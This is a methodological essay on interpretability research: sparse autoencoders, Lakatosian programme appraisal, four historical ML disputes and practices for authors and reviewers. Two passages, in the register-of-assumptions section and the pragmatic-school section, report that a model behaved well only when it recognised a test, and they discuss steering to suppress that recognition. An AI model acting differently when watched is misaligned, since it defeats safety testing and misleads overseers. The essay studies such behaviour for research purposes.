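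The programme has begun to make its own repairs. Some components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on how often a component is important. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs, which saves a lot of computing. This makes larger models easier to study but postpones the original goal of accounting for the whole network.

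### A core that is hard to lose

The verdict on a programme depends heavily on what its critics and defenders put in its core. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, where they defend the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain, a practice they call neuroconnectionism. Changes to an image that people hardly notice can make a network misclassify it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that current networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision more robust, and that the failure points to where researchers should look next. A follower of Popper might instead conclude that such networks are false models of human vision.

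They place particular architectures, training data and learning rules in the protective belt. The hard core is the use of neural networks as a computational language for stating theories about the brain. This choice makes the programme very hard to refute, because a language can be awkward or unproductive but not false. They judge the programme highly progressive, though they contribute to it themselves.

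SAE researchers could protect their own programme in the same way by calling sparse dictionaries a language for describing activations. Nobody has the authority to stop them, and they already disagree about what the core contains. Some of them would reject the core I first proposed above. For example, agarriga suggests that SAEs may start to work well once researchers find a better model of how networks represent concepts, and mentions one in which features are not directions. This places linearity in the protective belt, although many critics of SAEs treat it as part of the core.

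Doerig and colleagues do give a useful warning sign, which is that degenerating programmes often settle into repeatedly confirming very similar ideas. Another SAE with some readable features would fit that description, whatever the core is.

### How long to wait, and for what

Lakatos set no time limit for a degenerating programme to recover, so Paul Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a bit longer?" Feyerabend argued that requiring scientists to abandon degenerating programmes would end some that would have recovered, but that without this requirement the verdict has no practical force. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, who may carry on with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no full answer to the dilemma in Lakatos's writings.

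A case from psychology shows the danger of dismissing a research programme too soon. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported large gains in IQ scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

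*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a third verdict for programmes that outside constraints keep from making empirical progress, as in parts of fundamental physics where the decisive experiments are out of reach. This does little to defend SAEs, because researchers can train and test them on open models with modest resources, and the evidence has arrived quickly. However, the programme is only about three years old, so it has had far less time to make progress than the theories Lakatos studied.

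An engineering field may also not need novel predictions. A probe that reliably detects lies is useful even if nobody learns anything about language models from it. Lakatos did not require novel predictions of every research programme. Carnap's was philosophical and made no empirical predictions, so Lakatos asked whether the problems it solved were at least as important as the ones it had set out to solve.

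The right standard depends on the claim. The claim that an SAE reveals how a model works is scientific, so it should lead to correct predictions about new inputs and interventions. Someone who calls an SAE a useful tool is making a practical claim, and should show that it beats the simplest alternative on a task that matters to people outside the programme. It is a problem when researchers defend a scientific claim by pointing to usefulness, or a practical one by pointing to scientific promise.

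### Three cores, three verdicts

On the strongest reading, the core consists of three claims: every activation is a sum of features from one correct set, each feature is a single direction, and SAEs recover that set. This programme is degenerating. The weekday circle and the non-atomic features count directly against it, and the most successful repairs either concern the SAE itself or give up one of the three claims.

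A weaker core is the claim that networks represent many concepts in small linear subspaces, with only a few concepts active at once. With this core, the record is mildly progressive, because the curved-concept and cross-token repairs both led to the discovery of further facts about networks, and interventions on features have confirmed some surprising findings. The evidence is thin, since each repair rests on a handful of experiments, and critics can reasonably say that this core is so flexible that it rules out little.

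If the core is only that SAEs are useful for exploring a model, Lakatos's categories fit poorly, and the way to judge SAEs is to compare them with other tools. SAEs lose to probes in the best-known test with labelled data. Their advantage should lie in finding things nobody thought to label, but researchers have not yet compared them well with other exploration methods on this.

Parameter decomposition has the better record of stating predictions before testing them. Later experiments at least partly confirmed two of its predictions from 2025, but the method's own developers ran those experiments, on one small language model. The comparison would be much more informative if an independent team decomposed a larger model and, before removing particular components, stated which behaviours should change. SAE researchers could make their own predictions for the same model.

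## Checking the method against past cases in machine learning

Older disputes in machine learning offer a partial check on whether it helps to audit assumptions or to judge repairs as Lakatos did, because their outcomes are better known. Current disputes can't provide that check, since nobody yet knows, for example, whether parameter decomposition will outlast sparse autoencoders. In each of the four older disputes below, many researchers shared a belief that later failed or explained less than they had thought.

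### Perceptrons and the limits of one layer

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. A grid of inputs feeds a layer of "association units" through fixed connections, and the association units feed an output unit through adjustable weights. The output unit adds up the weighted signals and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights solves a task, his training procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

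For some tasks, no such setting exists. Suppose two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed an output unit directly, and the unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute XOR, it must switch on when exactly one input is 1:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

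One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. With input weights of 1 and an output threshold of 0.5, the network computes XOR:

| Inputs | Extra unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

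Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains two of them. One concerns parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. XOR is parity with two inputs. Minsky and Papert wanted each association unit to take input from only a small part of the grid, but they proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one unit takes input from the whole grid.

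The other concerns connectedness, or whether the active points form a single figure. One version of the proof uses the same algebra as XOR. Take a disconnected figure and two possible changes to it, so far apart that no association unit receives input from both. Either change alone connects the figure, but making both leaves it disconnected. Suppose the original total is s and the changes add a and b. To classify the original figure and each single change correctly, the perceptron must satisfy s ≤ θ, s + a > θ and s + b > θ. Then b is positive, so s + a + b > θ, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected.

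The proofs in *Perceptrons* are correct, but they cover only perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights and association units that each take input from a limited part of the image. For networks with more adjustable layers, Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Readers came to treat the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. Minsky and Papert had stated their assumption openly, but it became tacit when other people summarised their work.

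Olazaran found that the results were open to interpretation even at the time. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out in 1970 that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, so parity was a strange test for a model of perception. Perceptron researchers already knew about the limits. A 1961 review had used XOR to illustrate them, and in 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems, including a form of connectedness.

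Olazaran goes further and argues that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, so it cannot explain the ending. But his own interviews suggest that technical problems mattered a good deal. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, told him that he left the field mainly because he had tried repeatedly to train networks with several adjustable layers and failed. Widrow had moved to other work by the mid-1960s, before the book came out. Researchers knew that the proofs did not cover networks with extra layers, but they did not know how to train such networks.

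This is an example of Duhem's problem. The proofs counted against a combination of assumptions, including that a network has only one adjustable layer, and critics wrongly gave up the whole approach instead of that one restriction. In the 1980s, researchers revived the field by showing that back-propagation could train networks with several layers. Current language models are networks of this kind.

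An audit in 1969 would have separated Minsky and Papert's proofs from their guess about multilayer networks. Lakatos's test would have been less useful, because adding layers was a repair that produced few results until someone could train the resulting networks. By that test, neural networks looked like a degenerating programme at the time, and a funder who withdrew support for that reason would have made the same mistake as the critics.

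### Convolutional networks and absolute position

A convolutional network processes an image by applying the same small filter everywhere. In one dimension, with three weights, the filter computes

y(i) = w₁x(i − 1) + w₂x(i) + w₃x(i + 1)

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, just as the steering formula uses the same v. If the input moves one place to the right, so does the output. The sum of the outputs over all positions therefore doesn't depend on where the object is. Many researchers concluded from this that convolutional networks ignore an object's position in an image.

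The argument works for a single filter on an endless image, but real networks also discard some positions to save computation. A layer that keeps every second value, starting with the first, turns 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 0. Shifting the input by one place, to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, changes every output value, giving 1, 1, 1.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on three widely used image classifiers. Moving an image by a few pixels, sometimes only one, could change the classifiers' outputs drastically, and the more modern networks failed more often. Azulay and Weiss attributed the failures to the discarded positions and to the training photographs, in which objects tend to appear in similar places, so the networks had little chance to learn to handle objects elsewhere.

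Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested the assumption that these networks ignore position. If they did, it should be impossible to recover position from their activations. Islam and colleagues froze trained classifiers and trained a small read-out network to predict each location's coordinates from the activations. This worked much better than applying the read-out directly to the image. It also worked on blank images, which contain no objects that could indicate position.

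Part of the information came from padding, the border of zeros that networks add so that filters can run up to the edge of an image. Take a row of five 1s and a filter that adds each value to its two neighbours:

1, 1, 1, 1, 1 → 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 → 5, 8, 9, 8, 5

The first layer marks the edges of the image, and the second shows how far each position is from the nearest edge. Removing the padding made position harder to recover. Like any probe, the read-out shows only that the information is present, so the study does not establish that padding caused the errors Azulay and Weiss had found.

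Researchers blamed discarded positions and padding, and kept the shared filter. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) proposed blurring activations slightly before discarding any. This made predictions more stable under small shifts, as intended, and also raised accuracy on ordinary images. The accuracy gain makes the repair mildly progressive, though Azulay and Weiss found that such blurring only partly solved the problem. Researchers now know that a network made of convolutional layers can be sensitive to position even though each layer applies the same filters at every position.

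An audit could have found both weaknesses with simple algebra, by checking whether shifting the input of each operation in the network only shifts its output. The same mistake is possible with steering, since Heyman and Vandeputte's constant edits had uneven effects in later layers.

### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Batch normalisation rescales activations during training. For each unit, it takes the values x from a small batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns:

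y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization and reported that an image classifier reached the same accuracy with it in 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a network's activations as its weights change. As earlier layers learn, later layers receive different inputs and have to readjust. Keeping the mean and variance of those inputs fixed should reduce this readjustment.

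This explanation combines two claims, that normalisation reduces the shift and that less shift makes training faster. Faster training did not establish either claim. Ioffe and Szegedy had noted that the method also allowed higher learning rates (larger training steps), which might have been the real reason training was faster.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the second claim by putting the shift back. They trained three versions of an image classifier: one without normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation layer. The distribution of the noise changed at every training step, so the distribution of inputs to later layers kept shifting. The noisy version trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the unnormalised one, although its activations were less stable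 than either's. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalised network stopped it from training at all.

The next normalisation layer subtracts the mean and rescales again, so it may remove much of the added shift before the shift does any harm. The experiment does not rule out this possibility, which would also explain why the noise was fatal only without normalisation.

Their other experiment measured the shift more directly by comparing a layer's gradient, which determines how training changes the layer's weights, before and after an update to the earlier layers. Normalised networks showed about as much change as unnormalised ones, or more. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear operations, the gradient hardly changed without normalisation, but with normalisation the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated. This measure captures the readjustment that Ioffe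 and Szegedy had worried about, though a defender of the original explanation could object that it redefines internal covariate shift.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that the gradient changes less over a large training step. They also tried three other ways of rescaling activations. These shifted the distributions more than no normalisation did, but smoothed the loss and improved training about as much as batch normalisation. The old explanation gave no reason to expect this, so the new one was progressive to that extent.

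Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, emphasised the learning rate. Their 110-layer network could train at a rate of 0.1 with normalisation but needed 0.0001 without it. When they trained the normalised network at 0.0001 as well, it did no better than the unnormalised one. This fits the smoothness account, since a smoother loss allows larger steps, but the experiment doesn't show that smoothness was the cause. Bjorck and colleagues instead pointed to activations that grow out of control in deep networks unless they are rescaled.

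*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) shows that batch normalisation causes gradients to explode at the start of training in deep, fully connected networks, which is hard to reconcile with a general smoothing effect. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another proposal, that normalisation makes networks with skip connections rely on their shallower paths early in training.

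Part of the replacement theory was also wrong. Santurkar and colleagues had included a lemma that normalisation always gives a favourable starting point. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gives a counterexample with one neuron and three data points. If the neuron starts at the best weights for the unnormalised network, the lemma implies that those weights are also optimal with normalisation. They can't be, because the normalised network's gradient there is not zero. The counterexample refutes the lemma as a general rule, but it doesn't establish the broader claim the title suggests, that normalisation never helps at the start. It also doesn't affect the separate theorems about smoothness.

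The original explanation is still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents normalisation as a cure for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports the argument that smoothing is the better explanation, but calls the two complementary. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) adds that subtracting the mean keeps weights from drifting towards negative values. The method may well work for several reasons, and its success never depended on the first explanation being right.

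An audit does best on this case because writing out the two claims would have suggested both experiments, and researchers could have run them in 2015.

### Two scaling laws and a misplaced diagnosis

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large language model on little text or a smaller one on more. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations, then C is roughly 6ND. Researchers look for an exponent a that describes how the best model size grows with the budget:

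best N ∝ Cᵃ, and so best D ∝ C¹⁻ᵃ

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. They estimated that the best model size grows as computing power raised to an exponent of 0.88, or 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With 100 times the computing power, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 29 times as large trained on 3.5 times as much data, while an exponent of 0.50 implies increasing both tenfold.

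Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their estimate. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model a quarter of its size, trained on about four times as much data, would make better use of the same computing power. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, so in Lakatos's terms they had made a new prediction that came true.

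Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that Kaplan and colleagues had got a different answer mainly because of their learning-rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training (warm-up) and then lower it gradually (decay). Kaplan's group had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for every model. A model stopped early had not finished its decay, so its loss was higher than it needed to be, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

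Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the earlier set-up and correcting one thing after another. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Change, added to the ones above except where noted | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
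| Shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Match the decay to each training run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

Matching the decay accounted for only 0.03 of the exponent's total fall of 0.34. The last version used no decay and still agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues.

The other corrections mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues had left the last layer, which scores each possible next token, out of their measure of model size. This layer holds 94 per cent of the parameters that Porian and colleagues count in their smallest model, but only 8 per cent in their largest. Leaving it out makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. The fixed warm-up was also too long for small models, which had to train on extra tokens to get past it.

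The measured effect of each correction can depend on the order in which the corrections are made, but another of their results suggests that the order matters little here. When they tuned the optimiser first, the exponent was 0.717. Correcting the last layer and the warm-up accounts for the remaining fall of 0.22, from 0.717 to 0.497. In the original order, the same two corrections account for a fall of 0.23.

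Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had counted only "non-embedding" parameters, which leave out the vectors for the vocabulary. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the sizes of Hoffmann and colleagues' models:

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N is the non-embedding count

A model with a million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million parameters in total, but in a model with a billion, the two counts differ by less than 5 per cent. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann and colleagues' equation for the loss, switched to the non-embedding count and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's group had used. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute was 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's group had reported.

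They then trained five tiny models to check this. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when counting total parameters and 0.74 when excluding embeddings. Changing from Kaplan's type of decay schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation requires it to fall.

The two reanalyses agree about the parameter count but differ on other points. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 and did not identify the warm-up problem, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted exponent of 0.88. Neither group could reanalyze the original data, which are not public according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026).

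Hoffmann and colleagues' diagnosis was partly right. They had also mentioned the small size of Kaplan's models, and a learning-rate schedule includes the warm-up, which turned out to matter. But Porian and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's group varied only the decay in their evidence, and that later researchers took decay to be the cause. Anyone who made this mistake had to do separate training runs for each compute budget, which Porian and colleagues found roughly doubled the computing needed for a scaling study. Decay still lowers the loss, so developers have good reason to use it in the final training run.

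Chinchilla's success was evidence for the new exponent, but not for the explanation of why the old one had been wrong. Because one paper proposed both, readers can easily mistake evidence for the exponent as evidence for the explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' use of early, unfinished training runs. Readers could make the same mistake with the good scores of Jin and colleagues' steering flow.

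### How much the four cases prove

| Case | Would an audit have helped at the time? | Would Lakatos's test have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | Yes, but nobody could train the networks needed to test the assumption | No, it favoured giving up |
| Convolutional networks | Yes, simple algebra was enough | A little, in judging the blurring repair |
| Batch normalisation | Yes, and the experiments were already possible | A little, in comparing the explanations |
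| Scaling laws | Partly, because the list of suspects would have been long | Yes for the exponent, no for the diagnosis |

In all four cases, the result was sound, but people drew a broader conclusion than it supported. The proofs about perceptrons were valid, convolutional filters do treat every position alike, batch normalisation does speed up training, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher. To find the mistakes, researchers had to identify what else each conclusion assumed and vary only that, because checking the results again would not have exposed the problem.

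The mistake about perceptrons did much more harm than the one about batch normalisation, because it helped turn people away from an approach that later succeeded. Batch normalisation worked whatever the reason, so practitioners lost little by believing the wrong explanation, which may be why that explanation survived in textbooks. Lakatos's test was more useful for judging whether a repair had led to new facts than for predicting whether a programme would recover or explaining why a repair worked.

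Hindsight makes an audit look more effective than it would have been, because it is easy to list the right cause once someone else has found it. In 2022, a list of differences between the two scaling studies would also have included the datasets, the tokenisers and the way the models encoded position, with no indication that the last layer should be tested first. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have spent months on the wrong item.

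The choice of cases also favours the method. These cases are well known because an assumption failed in an interesting way, and tests that confirm what everyone believed get less attention. A challenged assumption can also survive, as linearity did in the Othello network, and tests can mislead, as the dispute over saliency maps showed. Because the four cases were picked for their fit, they can illustrate how an audit works but not how often it finds a real fault or wastes time. To estimate those rates, someone would have to choose a set of widely accepted explanations before knowing which would fail, and record the auditors' suspicions before anyone ran the tests.

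## Working practices for authors, reviewers and the field

Writing down a suspicion before the test prevents hindsight from making it seem more accurate than it was. Authors can do this in a table of the assumptions behind a paper's main claim, which they start before the results arrive and update afterwards.

### A register of assumptions

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release and found none. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

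Suppose the claim is that the model misbehaves about 8 per cent of the time when it does not realise it is being tested. Three rows of a register might look like this:

| Assumption | Conclusion that needs it | Cheapest test | Result that would count against it | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector carries recognition of tests and nothing else that affects behaviour | Recognition had been hiding the misbehaviour | Subtract random vectors, and vectors for unrelated concepts, of the same length | They raise misbehaviour about as much | The 8 per cent may be a side effect of the edit |
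| The same edit works at every token | The model no longer recognised tests at any point in its answers | Search the steered answers for remarks about being tested | The remarks persist in some places | The true rate may be higher |
| The edit has the right strength | The rate is 8 per cent, not some other figure | Repeat at half and at twice the strength | The rate keeps climbing instead of levelling off | Authors can report only a range |

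The rows list the claim's requirements, whether or not anyone has tested them. The first row's problem is distinguishing test recognition from side effects, which Google DeepMind's researchers themselves call a core difficulty of this work.

The second column keeps the register short because an assumption that supports no conclusion doesn't get a row. If the researchers claimed only that their edit raised the rate of misbehaviour in these tests, all three rows would be removed. Authors should fill in the last column before running the test, because afterwards they will be tempted to write "nothing".

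To decide what to test first, authors can divide each test's chance of changing the conclusion by the number of days it takes. A one-day test with a 20 per cent chance is a better start than a ten-day test with a 50 per cent chance.

The register covers much of the disclosure norm that Lin and Liu propose in *Position*. They also want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number the assumptions in a separate section. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where stating such assumptions gave critics something specific to challenge, though it did not end disputes. This precedent is weaker support for the practice than a measured improvement in accuracy would be.

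### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can work through five questions in order:

1. Which sentence states the main claim, and is it about the model's outputs or about what happens inside it?
2. What else must be true for the evidence to support that sentence?
3. If one of those things were false, would the experiment have come out differently?
4. How well did a null model and the simplest rival method do?
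5. Which sentence would the authors withdraw if their weakest assumption failed?

Lin and Liu expect some authors to answer such questions with boilerplate. One sign is an answer that would fit any paper using the same method, such as "we assume that features are approximately linear", with no figure for "approximately". Another is a validation score offered in place of an assumption, such as a large patching effect when the reviewer asked about idle routes. A third is a list of several assumptions when the authors would leave the abstract unchanged even if all of them failed.

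A reviewer who reads a paper and finds its analysis sensible may still be unable to tell whether another sensible analysis would have given a different answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their ratings of one another's work explained the spread in results.

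The question was ambiguous, which caused some of the disagreement. It could refer to the simple difference in red cards, or to the difference between players who are alike in position, size and other respects. Sociologists later chose the second meaning and ran 486 versions of the analysis. The standard deviation of their estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. Their estimates agreed more partly because the same people chose all the versions. The sociologists warned that the consistent answer could be wrong, since the data left out variables such as minutes played.

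### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through blood flow and oxygen. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues sent fMRI data from 108 people to 70 teams, which each tested the same nine hypotheses about which brain regions respond to features of a risky decision.

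No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent reported a significant result, and for three others 6 per cent did. Teams disagreed more on the remaining five, for which 21 to 37 per cent reported a significant result. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent.

The teams' brain maps agreed more than their conclusions did. Some teams reached different conclusions from very similar maps, and when the organisers pooled the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Comparing the maps also exposed mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps showing the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the brain's response to possible gains from its general response to the task.

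Like ordinary replication, though, a study of this kind cannot expose an assumption that every team shares.

### A fault that three software packages shared

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used a null model to find a shared fault in fMRI research. They took scans of healthy people at rest and analysed them as if an experiment had taken place. They ran 3 million such analyses with three leading software packages and a permutation test. Since there was no real effect to find, a sound method should have reported an effect in about 5 per cent of analyses.

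Methods that tested each voxel (a small cube of brain) separately stayed within this limit, but the packages' standard methods for finding clusters of active voxels exceeded it. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) explain in *Cluster failure revisited* that the cluster methods relied on two false assumptions. The first was that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the curve has a much longer tail, so chance produces large clusters more often than the software predicts. The second was that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain.

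A laboratory that checked one package against another could easily have missed the problem. Tightening the significance threshold from 5 per cent to 1 per cent didn't solve it either. That should cut false positives to 20 per cent of their former number, but in 18,000 further analyses with one package, it cut them only to 69 per cent.

The audit also had weaknesses. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results depended heavily on the resolution to which the software resampled the scans, a setting that Eklund and colleagues had left at its default and not discussed. *Cluster failure* also seemed to imply that a large part of the fMRI literature was affected. Eklund and colleagues narrowed this to "a number of fMRI studies" in *Errata for Cluster failure*, and later estimated that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 published studies had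 used the most problematic setting.

Another reply, *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, objects that the cluster methods fail only with a lenient threshold for what counts as part of a cluster, and that this was already well known. If so, the researchers behind some 2,300 studies did not know it.

The developers of one package have since replaced the bell curve with a longer-tailed one, but kept the assumption of uniform smoothness. Users of all three packages can now run permutation tests, which shuffle the real data to estimate what chance would produce and need neither assumption. These tests worked when researchers compared two groups but sometimes failed with a single group, where they assume that errors are symmetric. Eklund and colleagues got the right error rate on every dataset only after they also removed noise from sources such as breathing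 and heartbeat.

### What the field could organise

Interpretability researchers have advantages over neuroscientists here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly. If two teams study the same open model and fix any random settings, their results can differ only because of their choices.

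Many-team interpretability studies need few resources and are fairly easy to interpret. The organisers would need a precise question, to avoid the confusion that arose in the many-team study of red cards in football. They could give each team three unlabelled networks: a trained one, a null model and one with a planted mechanism. Each team would submit an explanation and predict the effects of interventions that the organisers run later. Some teams should work outside the usual methods, so that the organisers can find shared assumptions as well as differences. Marks and colleagues' exercise, in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, already has a known answer and competing teams. Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 steering methods uses common data, but one group made all the choices.

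Researchers can register a dated prediction and analysis plan before they run an experiment. Evidence for this practice comes from psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments. *Isolating the sources of pipeline-variability in group-level task-fMRI results* reports that 36 per cent of the repeats had positive results, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. One likely reason is that researchers and journals had mostly published analyses that gave positive results, and registering a plan in advance makes that kind of selection harder.

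Registration does not remove differences between analysts, since the 70 fMRI teams all knew their hypotheses in advance and still differed. It also needs adapting to interpretability, where an experiment may take ten minutes, so a researcher can run it first and register it afterwards. One solution is to register predictions about a model that another laboratory has not yet released.

A written forecast also lets researchers see whether they were too optimistic. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran markets in which researchers bet on what share of teams would report each effect. On average, outsiders forecast 69 per cent and people who had analysed the data forecast 60 per cent, but the true average was below a third.

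**Adversarial collaboration.** Researchers who disagree can design an experiment together and write down beforehand which results would change their minds. This would suit the dispute over why steering loses to prompting. Jin and colleagues could supply the flow and Xenos and colleagues the projected vector, so neither side could blame a loss on the other's poor tuning. The dispute over saliency maps is a reason to collaborate early, because critics questioned what the tests meant only after other researchers had begun to advertise that their methods passed them. It doesn't show how often such collaborations succeed. Opponents can also share an assumption. The flow and the projected vector both edit a single layer, so neither group has an obvious reason to propose testing that choice.

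**Replication across model families.** A method that fails on 40 per cent of models has a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of working on all three models an author tries. The chance is higher if the three come from one family, because their results are probably related. Da Silva and colleagues' results on up to 36 models suggest that this is a real danger for steering. Authors with small budgets could at least hold back one model from an unfamiliar family until they have finalised the method.

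**Support for rival approaches.** Funders can support a second approach while the first is winning, which individual researchers can seldom do. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He argues that even someone who thinks deeper theory can wait should hope that somebody else is working on it. The evidence for supporting rivals is historical, and people are more likely to remember neglected ideas that succeeded than ones that deserved neglect. A rival approach is more useful to fund if it drops an assumption that the leading methods share.

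### Questioning everything and filling in forms

Researchers who questioned every assumption would never finish a paper, which is why Lakatos thought a research programme needed a hard core of assumptions that its members don't question. A register is practical because authors test only the assumptions that a particular conclusion requires, and they can mark an assumption as untested and carry on. Lin and Liu also exempt papers that make no causal claims. This exemption creates a loophole, since authors could delete the word "causes" and leave readers to infer causation.

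Authors may also fill in a compulsory form by rote once they learn which answers get through review. Lin and Liu recognise this risk and offer templates for each method to make the answers specific, but authors can copy templates too. Editors could ask for fewer assumptions and better tests, since one assumption with a test that could have failed is more informative than ten without such a test.

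### The pragmatic school

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind guards against self-deception differently, by measuring its progress on proxy tasks. In late 2025 the team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It aims to help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) turn out well. The team first picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task, which is an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, the goal might be to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the task might be to suppress this behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and develop complicated ones only if these fail.

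The team's main evidence is its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little from the first half of that year. Nobody knew how much a given reduction in reconstruction error was worth. The team learned more from tasks such as comparing SAEs with linear probes. The SAEs did worse than the probes, but the team still found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. It reached these conclusions without first settling whether features are linear or sparse.

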